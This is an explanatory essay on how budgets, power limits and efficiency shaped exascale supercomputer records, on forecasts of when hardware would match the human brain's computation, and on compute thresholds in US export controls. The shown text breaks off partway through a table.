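That was far beyond the budget of any supercomputer centre, but AI companies now spend that much. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre alone has about two-thirds of the power that Kogge considered absurd. Electricity limited the size of supercomputers largely because their buyers couldn't afford more of it, which mostly supports the premise that budgets set the number of units.

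Reliability is a better objection to that premise, because a machine with more of the same parts fails more often. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimated that an exascale machine would run for only tens of minutes between interruptions unless engineers made a determined effort to prevent them.

Better chips help because a machine needs fewer of them to reach a given speed. The most promising design that Kogge's group considered had about 224,000 processor chips, while Frontier has about 38,000 graphics chips and 9,400 ordinary processors. When failures limit the number of parts, a higher speed requires better parts or better ways of working around failures, so a record beyond that limit is evidence of technical progress even if the machine was very expensive.

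### The 20-megawatt limit

DARPA asked Kogge's group to keep the machine within 20 megawatts and 500 racks. American planners adopted the same power limit. For example, *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* lists three main constraints: a purchase price under $200 million, a power draw under 20 megawatts, and delivery in 2018.

The 20-megawatt limit came from comparing electricity costs with the purchase price. A $100 million machine that lasts five years costs $20 million a year, and so does 20 megawatts of electricity at $1 million per megawatt per year. With a larger power draw, electricity over the machine's life would have cost more than the machine itself. According to JASON, 20 megawatts was also a typical load for a large data centre.

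The power limit turned a target for speed into a target for energy efficiency:

10^18 FLOP/s / (20 × 10^6 watts) = 50 gigaflop/s per watt

Two copies of a machine are twice as fast but use twice the power, so buying copies doesn't bring an operator closer to this target. Oak Ridge's Jaguar, the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2009, delivered 0.328 gigaflop/s per watt. Its efficiency would have had to improve about 150-fold to meet the target.

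The same 20-megawatt limit allows 20 picojoules per operation at an exaflop/s. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, so each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt at that speed. Kogge reported that in 2007 the arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 picojoules per operation. He expected this to fall to between 5 and 10, but moving the numbers takes far more energy than calculating with them. A typical operation has two 64-bit inputs and one 64-bit result, which may have to travel between chips or even between racks. With this movement included, his group expected conventional designs to need at least 1,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, or a gigawatt for an exaflop/s.

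The group then designed a machine from scratch. Each chip had memory attached directly to it and 742 simple processor cores, which ran at a low voltage to save energy. The design still needed 67 megawatts. Kogge wrote that a later study put the real figure closer to 500 megawatts, because the design had assumed that programs would find most of their data nearby.

Frontier met the target seven years after DARPA's date. Data Center Dynamics' *US plans exascale supercomputers 5-10x more powerful than Frontier* gave Frontier's speed as 1.102 exaflop/s and its power as 20 megawatts, or 55 gigaflop/s per watt. *Frontier Exascale Architecture* (Holmen, 2024) compared Frontier with its predecessors at Oak Ridge. The last column below shows Holmen's peak speed figures divided by his power figures.

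| Machine | Peak speed, petaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Petaflop/s per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2.3 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Titan | 27 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Summit | 200 | 13 | 15 |
| Frontier | 2,000 | 29 | 69 |

Peak speed grew 870-fold from Jaguar to Frontier, while power consumption grew about fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, higher power consumption accounts for 21 per cent of the growth in speed and better efficiency for 79 per cent. Matching Frontier's peak with copies of Jaguar would have required about 6,000 megawatts.

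### Spending within a power limit

A larger budget still helps under a power limit, because the buyer can order more chips and run them more slowly. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage. If an operator lowers both speed and voltage by 20 per cent, each chip uses about half as much power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With 25 per cent more chips, the machine is as fast as before but uses 36 per cent less power.

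The choice of 20 megawatts also depended on a $100 million budget. Under the original reasoning, a $600 million machine with a five-year life could use 120 megawatts before its electricity cost more than its hardware. Frontier's $600 million contract included development and support, but even half that sum would justify 60 megawatts. DOE later loosened the limit, allowing between 20 and 60 megawatts in its request for ideas about Frontier's successors, according to The Next Platform. The publication noted that a machine twice as large as Frontier, with twice the power, could already run twice as fast.

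A looser limit could have brought the exascale date forward by several years. Summit arrived at Oak Ridge in 2018 with a peak of 200 petaflop/s and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Five Summits would have had a combined peak of one exaflop/s for about $1 billion and 65 megawatts. A few more would have made up for the gap between peak and HPL speed, if the network could connect them all. By DOE's rule of thumb, five years of electricity for five Summits would have cost $325 million, much less than the machines. The date of Frontier's record therefore reflects both energy efficiency and what DOE was willing to buy.

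Not every exascale machine meets the efficiency target. The figures below come from TOP500.

| Machine | HPL speed, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Megawatts per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, passed an exaflop/s but used nearly twice the planners' power limit. JUPITER reached the same speed with 21 per cent less power than the limit allowed.

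Even the stricter milestone doesn't guarantee a comparable improvement in scientific work. Kogge's group wanted an exascale machine to have a thousand times the speed, memory and storage of the first petascale machines. *Frontier* explains that costs didn't fall a thousandfold, so the laboratory was limited in how much it could buy of many of these resources. JASON had warned in 2013 that a 20-megawatt machine would probably have too little memory, and too slow a connection to it, for many of DOE's programs. JASON also found that the laboratories' national security work had no particular need for exascale speed by 2020, and recommended more research and some intermediate machines with better memory instead.

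### What large orders pay for

Spending more on a single purchase doesn't make the technology better, but large purchases can lead to better technology later because they pay for research and give manufacturers practice.

According to OLCF's *The Road to Exascale* (2021), the US Department of Energy (DOE) began formal exascale research programmes with suppliers in 2012. These included FastForward, which worked with makers of processors, memory and storage to reduce power use and improve reliability, and DesignForward, which worked with the companies that assemble whole systems. In 2018 DOE said it would commit up to $1.8 billion to developing exascale hardware.

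Some of the results went into products for other buyers. AMD designed a special version of its server processor for Frontier, with a faster connection to the graphics chips. It also made each half of the new two-part graphics chip twice as fast at 64-bit arithmetic as the previous generation's chip. The Italian energy company Eni later bought a supercomputer with the same design as Frontier, and then one with El Capitan's design. Four of the ten fastest machines in 2026 use AMD processors. AMD might have developed similar chips anyway, but without DOE's orders it would have had less reason to give them fast 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers rarely need.

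The most important step towards exascale was the use of GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for the larger market of computer games. Oak Ridge turned to them for Titan, Jaguar's successor, after Intel cancelled the chip the laboratory had planned to use. DOE paid to adapt GPUs for science, but video game players had already paid for much of their development. Al Geist, the chief technology officer for the Frontier project, told OLCF that exascale had needed "very incremental steps" and no exotic technology.

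Learning in production often follows an experience curve. Each time a manufacturer doubles the total number of units it has ever made, the cost per unit falls by roughly the same percentage. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern for aircraft in 1936. If the cost falls by a share r with each doubling, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − r)^(number of doublings)

The effect of an order depends on how many units the manufacturer has already made. Suppose that r is 20 per cent. If a manufacturer has made a million chips, an order the size of Frontier's (about 38,000 graphics chips) is only about a twentieth of a doubling, which lowers the cost by 1.2 per cent. LineShine has 45,360 custom processors. If the manufacturer had made only 5,000 before, the order would be 3.3 doublings and would lower the cost by about 52 per cent. (The 20 per cent and the earlier production numbers are invented.)

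Experience curves are also hard to interpret because production and research usually grow together. A manufacturer's costs may fall because its workers have made more chips or because its engineers have found a better process. Either way, the gain appears in the price of later machines. The speed of a record-breaking machine doesn't measure how much the manufacturer learned by building it.

Supercomputer orders influence chip design less than they used to. *Ride the Wave* describes scientific computing as a niche that depends on hardware and software designed for much larger markets. Chip designers are giving up some high-precision arithmetic to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. In 2021 OLCF thought private companies were unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new generation of supercomputers. AI companies have since spent many times that, so more of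 the research and production experience now comes from their orders than from efforts to set HPL records.

### LineShine and El Capitan

LineShine took the TOP500 record from El Capitan in June 2026 with a lead of about 22 per cent. Dividing each machine's speed into power and efficiency gives

speed: 2.198 / 1.809 ≈ 1.22

power: 42.2 / 29.7 ≈ 1.42

efficiency: 52.07 / 60.94 ≈ 0.85

LineShine uses 42 per cent more power than El Capitan but gets 15 per cent less speed from each watt. If El Capitan used as much power as LineShine at its present efficiency, it would reach 2.57 exaflop/s and be 17 per cent faster than LineShine.

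El Capitan's owners could probably have kept the record by adding racks of the same design. Matching LineShine would take about 20 more racks on top of El Capitan's 87, if speed per rack kept falling with size as it does between Tuolumne and El Capitan, and the larger machine would use around 36 megawatts. The record is therefore no evidence that China has overtaken the United States in the technology for building fast, efficient supercomputers.

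LineShine leads El Capitan on HPL because it achieves 80 per cent of its theoretical peak speed, compared with 64 per cent for El Capitan. Its peak is slightly lower, at 2.74 exaflop/s against El Capitan's 2.82. The higher percentage may partly reflect a good network and well-tuned software, and partly the way TOP500 calculates peak speed, which uses a chip's advertised clock rate even if the chip runs at a different rate during the test.

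An AI developer would have little reason to prefer LineShine. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, a low-precision test on which El Capitan is 2.1 times as fast. If each machine uses about as much power on that test as on HPL, El Capitan also does three times as much work per watt.

The machine is still a considerable technical achievement. It uses a Chinese-designed processor, the LX2, with 304 cores based on designs from the British company Arm. It has 45,360 of these processors, and its peak speed works out to about 60 teraflop/s of 64-bit arithmetic for each. A Chinese interconnect called LingQi links them, and the system runs a Chinese operating system. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names Lu Yutong, a professor there, as the chief designer.

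LineShine also leads on HPCG, which depends heavily on memory and communication, so its lead isn't limited to the dense arithmetic of HPL. It scored 22.00 petaflop/s, 26 per cent more than El Capitan. El Capitan is still about 13 per cent better per watt on HPCG, again using the power figures from HPL. Because LineShine has no separate accelerators, it may also suit older scientific programs that haven't been rewritten for GPUs.

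American export controls restrict which chips China can buy. LineShine shows that Chinese engineers can design fast 64-bit processors and connect tens of thousands of them without depending on Nvidia or AMD, but not that the processors are cheap to make. TOP500 publishes no prices, so its figures can't show whether LineShine cost more or less per FLOP/s than El Capitan. A government that wanted to prove its independence from foreign suppliers might accept a high price.

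### Machines outside the TOP500

A machine appears on the TOP500 only if someone submits a result for it, and many operators don't. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among them.

Frontier holds the first exascale result on the TOP500, but an unlisted machine may have reached that speed earlier. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported in November 2025 that China had several exascale-class systems but no longer took part in the ranking. LineShine was China's first new entry in three years, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

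The number of listed machines is an equally poor guide to a country's capacity. China had 227 systems on the list in 2019, according to CDRinfo, but only 18 in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The count fell because Chinese operators largely stopped reporting their supercomputers, not because the country lost them.

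Most private AI clusters are also missing from the list, and some could probably beat LineShine on the test used to rank it. Microsoft's Eagle, which is listed, reached 561 petaflop/s with 14,400 H100s, or about 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, about 56,400 H100s would match LineShine. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s at one site by September 2024, enough for about 3.9 exaflop/s. Even at 60 per cent of Eagle's speed per chip, it would have reached 2.3 exaflop/s, more than the 1.742 exaflop/s that put El Capitan in first place in November 2024.

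This is only an estimate, because nobody has published an HPL result for Colossus. A company has little reason to run the test, since it would take the chips away from paid work and a good score would require weeks of tuning. The same calculation wouldn't work for many newer clusters, because their totals in H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, and some recent AI chips have much less hardware for 64-bit arithmetic than the H100.

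The November 2026 TOP500 list captures little of the recent growth in computing. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the ten fastest machines since June and only 27 new systems among the 500, the fewest ever. The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, reached 343 petaflop/s and ranked twelfth. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 9 per cent a year. By comparison, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

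Those two rates cover different machines and precisions, so comparing them can't show how much of the world's computing is missing from the list. ITPro reports that TOP500 attributes the small number of newcomers to AI companies, whose purchases have made memory and other components hard for supercomputer centres to get. The small number doesn't mean that hardware has stopped improving. Five large American cloud companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

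After Frontier's record, DOE estimated from the previous 20 years' trend that systems with 10 to 20 exaflop/s of 64-bit speed would appear from about 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics. In November 2026 the fastest machine on the list reaches 2.2 exaflop/s. At Eagle's speed per chip, 10 exaflop/s would take about 257,000 H100s, and chipmakers now sell more H100-equivalents than that in a month. Building a network for so many chips would be difficult, but the main obstacle may be that the companies with enough money and chips have no use for a faster 64-bit machine.

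## Hardware as powerful as the human brain

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have tried to predict when computers will match the human brain in operations per second. This milestone has no date until someone says how much the computer may cost. Suppose that the brain's work takes C FLOP/s, that a dollar buys P FLOP/s today, and that the price of computing falls tenfold every D years. A buyer with a budget of B dollars must then wait

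years = D × log10(C / (B × P))

If the answer is negative, the buyer could have had the computer already.

### A $1,000 brain or a $1 million brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power and that their successors would pass it in about ten years. But he didn't expect anyone to use those successors for work that any person can do, because they would cost tens of millions of dollars and could solve physics problems that nothing else could. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense once hardware as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

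Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, put the relevant price for hardware as powerful as the human brain near $1 million. A computer that runs day and night for three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour does about $1.3 million of work. Even at 40 hours a week, it would do over $300,000 of work. At those shorter hours, a $1,000 computer would cost 16 cents an hour, so companies would have had good reason to buy one long before the price fell to $1,000.

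The difference between the two dates depends only on the ratio of the budgets:

gap = D × log10($1,000,000 / $1,000) = 3 × D

Grace assumed that prices fell tenfold every four years, which makes the gap 12 years. If computing per dollar grows at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, a tenfold fall in price takes 5.8 years and the gap is about 17 years. The brain's FLOP/s cancels out of this calculation, so two people who agree about neuroscience and chips can still disagree about the date by about 17 years.

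Grace's price is the better guide to when a finished product would sell, but her calculation assumes that the software already exists. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI would progress faster if funders gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers who each have a computer costing $100,000 a year get brain-scale hardware in year 20, while ten researchers who each have one costing $10 million a year get it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then to write the programs.

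### Forecasts with shrinking budgets

Moravec's forecasts moved later mainly because he assumed a smaller budget. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls estimating in 1974 that the brain does about 10^12 operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could match it within ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million single-chip computers. By the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 10^14 operations per second by about 2030.

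In the 1970s he had found that transistor prices were falling a hundredfold each decade, or tenfold every five years. At that rate, raising the brain estimate from 10^12 to 10^14 adds ten years, and cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds 32 years. Together these changes move the date from 1984 to 2026, and the smaller budget accounts for three-quarters of the delay.

According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions per second over this period, because budgets fell as fast as the price of computing.

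### Estimating the brain's computation

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges or movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, or 10^9 instructions per second in total. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the brain at 10^14 instructions per second. Grace converts this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a formula fitted to past computers.

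In the 1980s, Moravec had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume and got only 10^13 instructions per second. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because it is a thin sheet with a regular structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg counted signals between small groups of cortical neurons. He assumed 10^14 links, each carrying 100 signals a second, which gives 10^16 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, that is a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure of 10^14 instructions per second.

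The inventor Ray Kurzweil also settled on 10^16 calculations per second as the speed needed to reproduce what the brain does without copying every detail. One of his earlier estimates multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16.

In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to simulate the brain. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Grace lists the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. Simulating a network of neurons that send each other brief pulses takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Simulating the electrical activity inside each neuron's branches takes 10^22 FLOP/s, and also tracking the chemicals involved in metabolism raises this to 10^25 FLOP/s.

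For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He gave most weight to estimating the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform the same tasks. To illustrate with round numbers, 10^14 connections that each carry one signal a second, at 10 FLOP per signal, would need 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible with this method. He gave less weight to scaling up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did, and only briefly discussed estimates based on how much information the brain's cells exchange.

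The remaining method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each erasure, about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

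Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His figures estimate how much would be enough, so a program that works differently from the brain might need much less.

### Which estimates hardware has passed

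Nvidia's B200, a current AI chip, has a peak speed of about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In a large cluster, it costs about $50,000 including its share of servers and networking, or $22,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. The table uses 16-bit peak speeds.

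| Estimate | FLOP/s | Hardware cost | Passed for $1,000? | Passed for $1 million? | Passed by the largest data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Grace | 3 × 10^13 | $660 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $22,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $220,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 | $2.2 million | No | No | Yes |
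| Sandberg and Bostrom, pulses between neurons | 10^18 | $22 million | No | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $22 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 10^22 | $220 billion | No | No | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | $220 trillion | No | No | No |

Two of these answers change if the chips reach only 40 per cent of their peak speed. Hardware that matches Moravec's estimate would then cost about $1,650, and the largest data centre would fall short of 10^21. In 64-bit arithmetic, LineShine exceeds the estimate of 10^18 but none of the higher ones.

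The $660 also covers only a share of a much more expensive chip, with very little memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's connections store about 100 terabytes, and he expected computers to have roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second. An H100 has one byte for every 12,500 FLOP/s. Three per cent of an H100 is fast enough to match his estimate of the brain's speed, but holding 100 terabytes in the chips' own memory would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost over $30 million at $26,000 each. Cheaper kinds of memory could hold the data, but a program that needed all of it many times a second would run slowly. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so his estimates don't show that any particular computer could do the brain's work.

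Even with a fixed budget and a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power, the date when hardware matches the brain depends on which price trend a forecaster extrapolates. Grace reports that Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million project to afford 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019 on the supercomputer trend and in 2042 on the trend for ordinary commercial computers. Their dates for all three levels of computing power imply that the price of computing falls tenfold every 3.6 years on the first trend and every 6.4 years on the second.

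The supercomputer dates seem to fit a budget of $100 million better than $1 million. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, reached about 10^15 FLOP/s and cost roughly $100 million. With a tenfold improvement every 3.6 years, $100 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. $1 million would buy the same capacity two tenfold steps later, in about 2026. At the table's price of $22 million and an improvement of 49 per cent a year, 10^18 FLOP/s will cost $1 million in about eight years, which is between the two forecasts.

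Grace's own forecast date was too early. In 2015 she estimated that 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $100,000 an hour and calculated that this would fall to $100, the price of an expensive worker, by 2027. It now costs about $840 an hour, with the cost of the hardware spread over three years. Prices have fallen roughly 120-fold since 2015, while the trend she used implied a drop of nearly 800-fold.

### Hardware or algorithms

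Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" in his exchange with Hanson. He pointed out that programs for chess, reading text and recognising speech had improved as their computers got faster. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those problems because they seemed limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, so progress in chess was weak evidence about the rest of the field.

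Moravec's doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought algorithms were the main obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He saw no guarantee that, with the ideas of the time, even a billion times more processing power would be enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

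If hardware were nearly all that mattered, human-level AI should have appeared soon after researchers could use enough of it. Virginia Tech's System X reached 10^13 FLOP/s in 2003, and nothing like human-level AI appeared in the next few years. Grace explains that passing the milestone without such a result would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. But this test works only if the estimate of the brain's computing power is right, and someone who believes that the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s can say that System X was 100,000 times too slow. Moravec could add that such machines were not available for robotics research.

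The evidence that hardware isn't enough is stronger for copying a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If simulating a human brain takes 10^22 FLOP/s, scaling by the number of neurons gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the worm, or 3 per cent of an H100's peak. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Scientists still didn't know enough about how its neurons work.

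The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a simulated human brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre could run 37 to 150 of them. But the post reports that experts expect the first human brain simulations in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless advanced AI speeds up the work. Scientists would first have to slice, stain and image a brain, then work out what each part does. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites an estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for the images, plus $7 to $21 billion for people to check the traced connections. The checking would cost hundreds of times as much as hardware with 10^18 FLOP/s.

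*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) treats hardware, scanning and neuroscience as separate obstacles and runs 100,000 scenarios, with project hardware budgets from $1 million to $1 billion. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in only 32 per cent and neuroscience in 51 per cent. As Sandberg says, these percentages mostly reflect his guesses. In the model, hardware can matter even when it isn't the last obstacle, because if it becomes cheap first, a breakthrough in neuroscience could let people run thousands of simulated brains almost immediately.

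Researchers can measure how much hardware and algorithms each contributed to progress in computer chess, because old programs still run on new computers. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano reported experiments on the level of play that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern algorithms could reach that level with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware cut the cost of computing by a factor of far more than 1,000. For the level that programs reached in 2015, however, algorithms looked much more important, because the old programs gained too little from extra computing to catch up. The share of progress that comes from hardware therefore depends on the level of performance being considered.

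### The cost of training a brain-sized system

Moravec and Grace asked what it would cost to run a program as capable as a brain. Training a modern AI program takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and about 10^10 to classify a picture. A language model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, less than half an H100's peak. If training it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is as much arithmetic as running it at this speed for 40,000 years.

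Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore built her 2020 forecast around training compute. She used estimates of the brain's computation to judge how large a system might have to be, and from that how much computing it would take to train. She combined this with forecasts of hardware prices, better algorithms and how much a developer would be willing to spend. The wiki page *Moore's Law* gives her figures as roughly 10^16 FLOP/s to run the system and 10^33 FLOP to train it.

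The largest published estimate for a training run by mid-2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $385 million in hardware and electricity. At the same price per operation, 10^33 FLOP would cost $770 trillion. If price-performance grew 49 per cent a year, the cost would fall by a third each year, and a developer with $1 billion would have to wait 34 years to afford the run, while one with $1 trillion would wait 17. Better algorithms could shorten both waits. Cotra's model takes the budget as an explicit input, so a reader who expects higher spending can see how much earlier the forecast date becomes.

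Cotra also considered other amounts of training compute, which she called anchors. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, described several of them. One is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 years come to about 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs have already used hundreds of times that much. Another is all the computation evolution took to produce people, which gives a much later date. According to Kosoy, Cotra gave most weight to training a network of roughly the brain's size with current methods.

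### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that none of these quantities can be used to estimate how much computing AI needs, because brains and computers work so differently that matching one of their inputs has no special meaning. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when a suitable computer uses about 20 watts, as the brain does. Yudkowsky saw no better reason to trust a date based on matching the brain's operations than one based on matching its power. The two dates differ, since an H100 matches Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s but uses about 700 watts.

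*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* uses Moravec as a warning. In an imagined dialogue, he predicts human-level AI around 2010, based on his estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* says that hardware reached this level in 2008, two years ahead of his forecast, and suggests that Cotra could explain the absence of human-level AI by the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky concluded more broadly that the brain comparison itself was unfounded.

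Christiano thought this misread Moravec, and the disagreement is about which hardware budget matters. In the passage he quoted from Moravec's earlier work, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect major effects from AI somewhere between those dates. The supercomputer forecast was cautious, since System X had reached 10^13 FLOP/s for about $5 million by 2003. The lack of major effects from AI by 2010 is evidence against the view that they would come once supercomputers reached this speed, but not yet against the view that they would come once $1,000 computers did.

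This defence of Moravec doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, because a forecast with a stated budget can still be based on the wrong amount of computing. Carl Shulman, another commenter, gave a different reason to focus on hardware. Computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so computing is the input that has changed most. Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers can still keep improving algorithms. She doubted that any amount of extra computing would have let an early chatbot program compete with GPT-3.

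Kosoy suggested that biology might still give an upper limit on the computing needed for human-level AI. If engineers can eventually find algorithms as good as the brain's, they shouldn't need more computing than the brain does. But hardware could pass that limit many years before anyone finds the algorithms, so we can't predict the date of human-level AI from the limit alone.

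## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who use a computing threshold to decide who must follow a rule have to choose both the number and what it measures. In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by the speed of each machine, and buyers could get around the limit by connecting several slower ones.

### Export limits of the 1990s

American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, Russia and India, which might use them to develop weapons. Manufacturers rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from its design.

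The government had to keep raising the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the early steps. In 1996, civilian buyers in these countries could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. The government set a single limit of 28,000 in August 2000, then raised it to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold in the eight years since 1993, which is an average increase by a factor of about 2.4 each year.

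Officials based the new limits on the computers that manufacturers would soon sell in large numbers. In August 2000 they expected a four-processor computer with about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn and an eight-processor one with 26,000 early the next year. With a limit of 28,000, neither would need a licence.

By May 1999, however, people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government adopted 15 months later. In theory, combining three of the new 24,000-MTOPS computers would have been enough to reach that level. A computing centre in India that was on the US government's list of worrying customers advertised its clusters. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

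The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of ordinary workstations as a high-performance computer, but the licensing system rated only the machine in the shipment. Experts gave GAO several ideas for fixing this. Officials could rate a computer by the most processors it could hold, so that a buyer couldn't avoid the limit by ordering it with one processor and adding three later, but the buyer could still connect several computers after delivery. Officials could also restrict networking equipment, but factories around the world already made it cheaply. A third proposal would have required a licence for any machine fast enough to enter the TOP500. This limit would have risen automatically as technology improved, but it too would have missed clusters of slower machines.

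Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a large computer. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster didn't match a stand-alone machine, but the State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. By 2002 GAO was warning that higher limits would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. GAO's two reports are compatible if the old limits made computing slower and more expensive for these countries but didn't keep them below any particular speed.

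The limits also had little connection with danger. A 1998 study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress on the August 2000 limit covered only 22. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase was also inadequately justified, because the president's report again left out some military uses and didn't assess their effect on national security. By 2002, computers within the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control.

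The government also forecast that ten named companies would sell servers near the new limit in early 2002, but only one did. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (US Department of Commerce, 2006), the department replaced MTOPS with a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, in 2006. However, a better formula for rating one machine doesn't stop a buyer from connecting several machines that are each below the limit.

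### Chips, clusters, models and budgets

Modern rules measure four different things, and buying more copies of a chip affects each of them differently.

| What the rule measures | Example | Effect of buying more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | US limits on exports of AI chips | Never crosses the limit, but can match the capacity of faster chips |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second in a revoked US order | Crosses it if the chips share a fast network |
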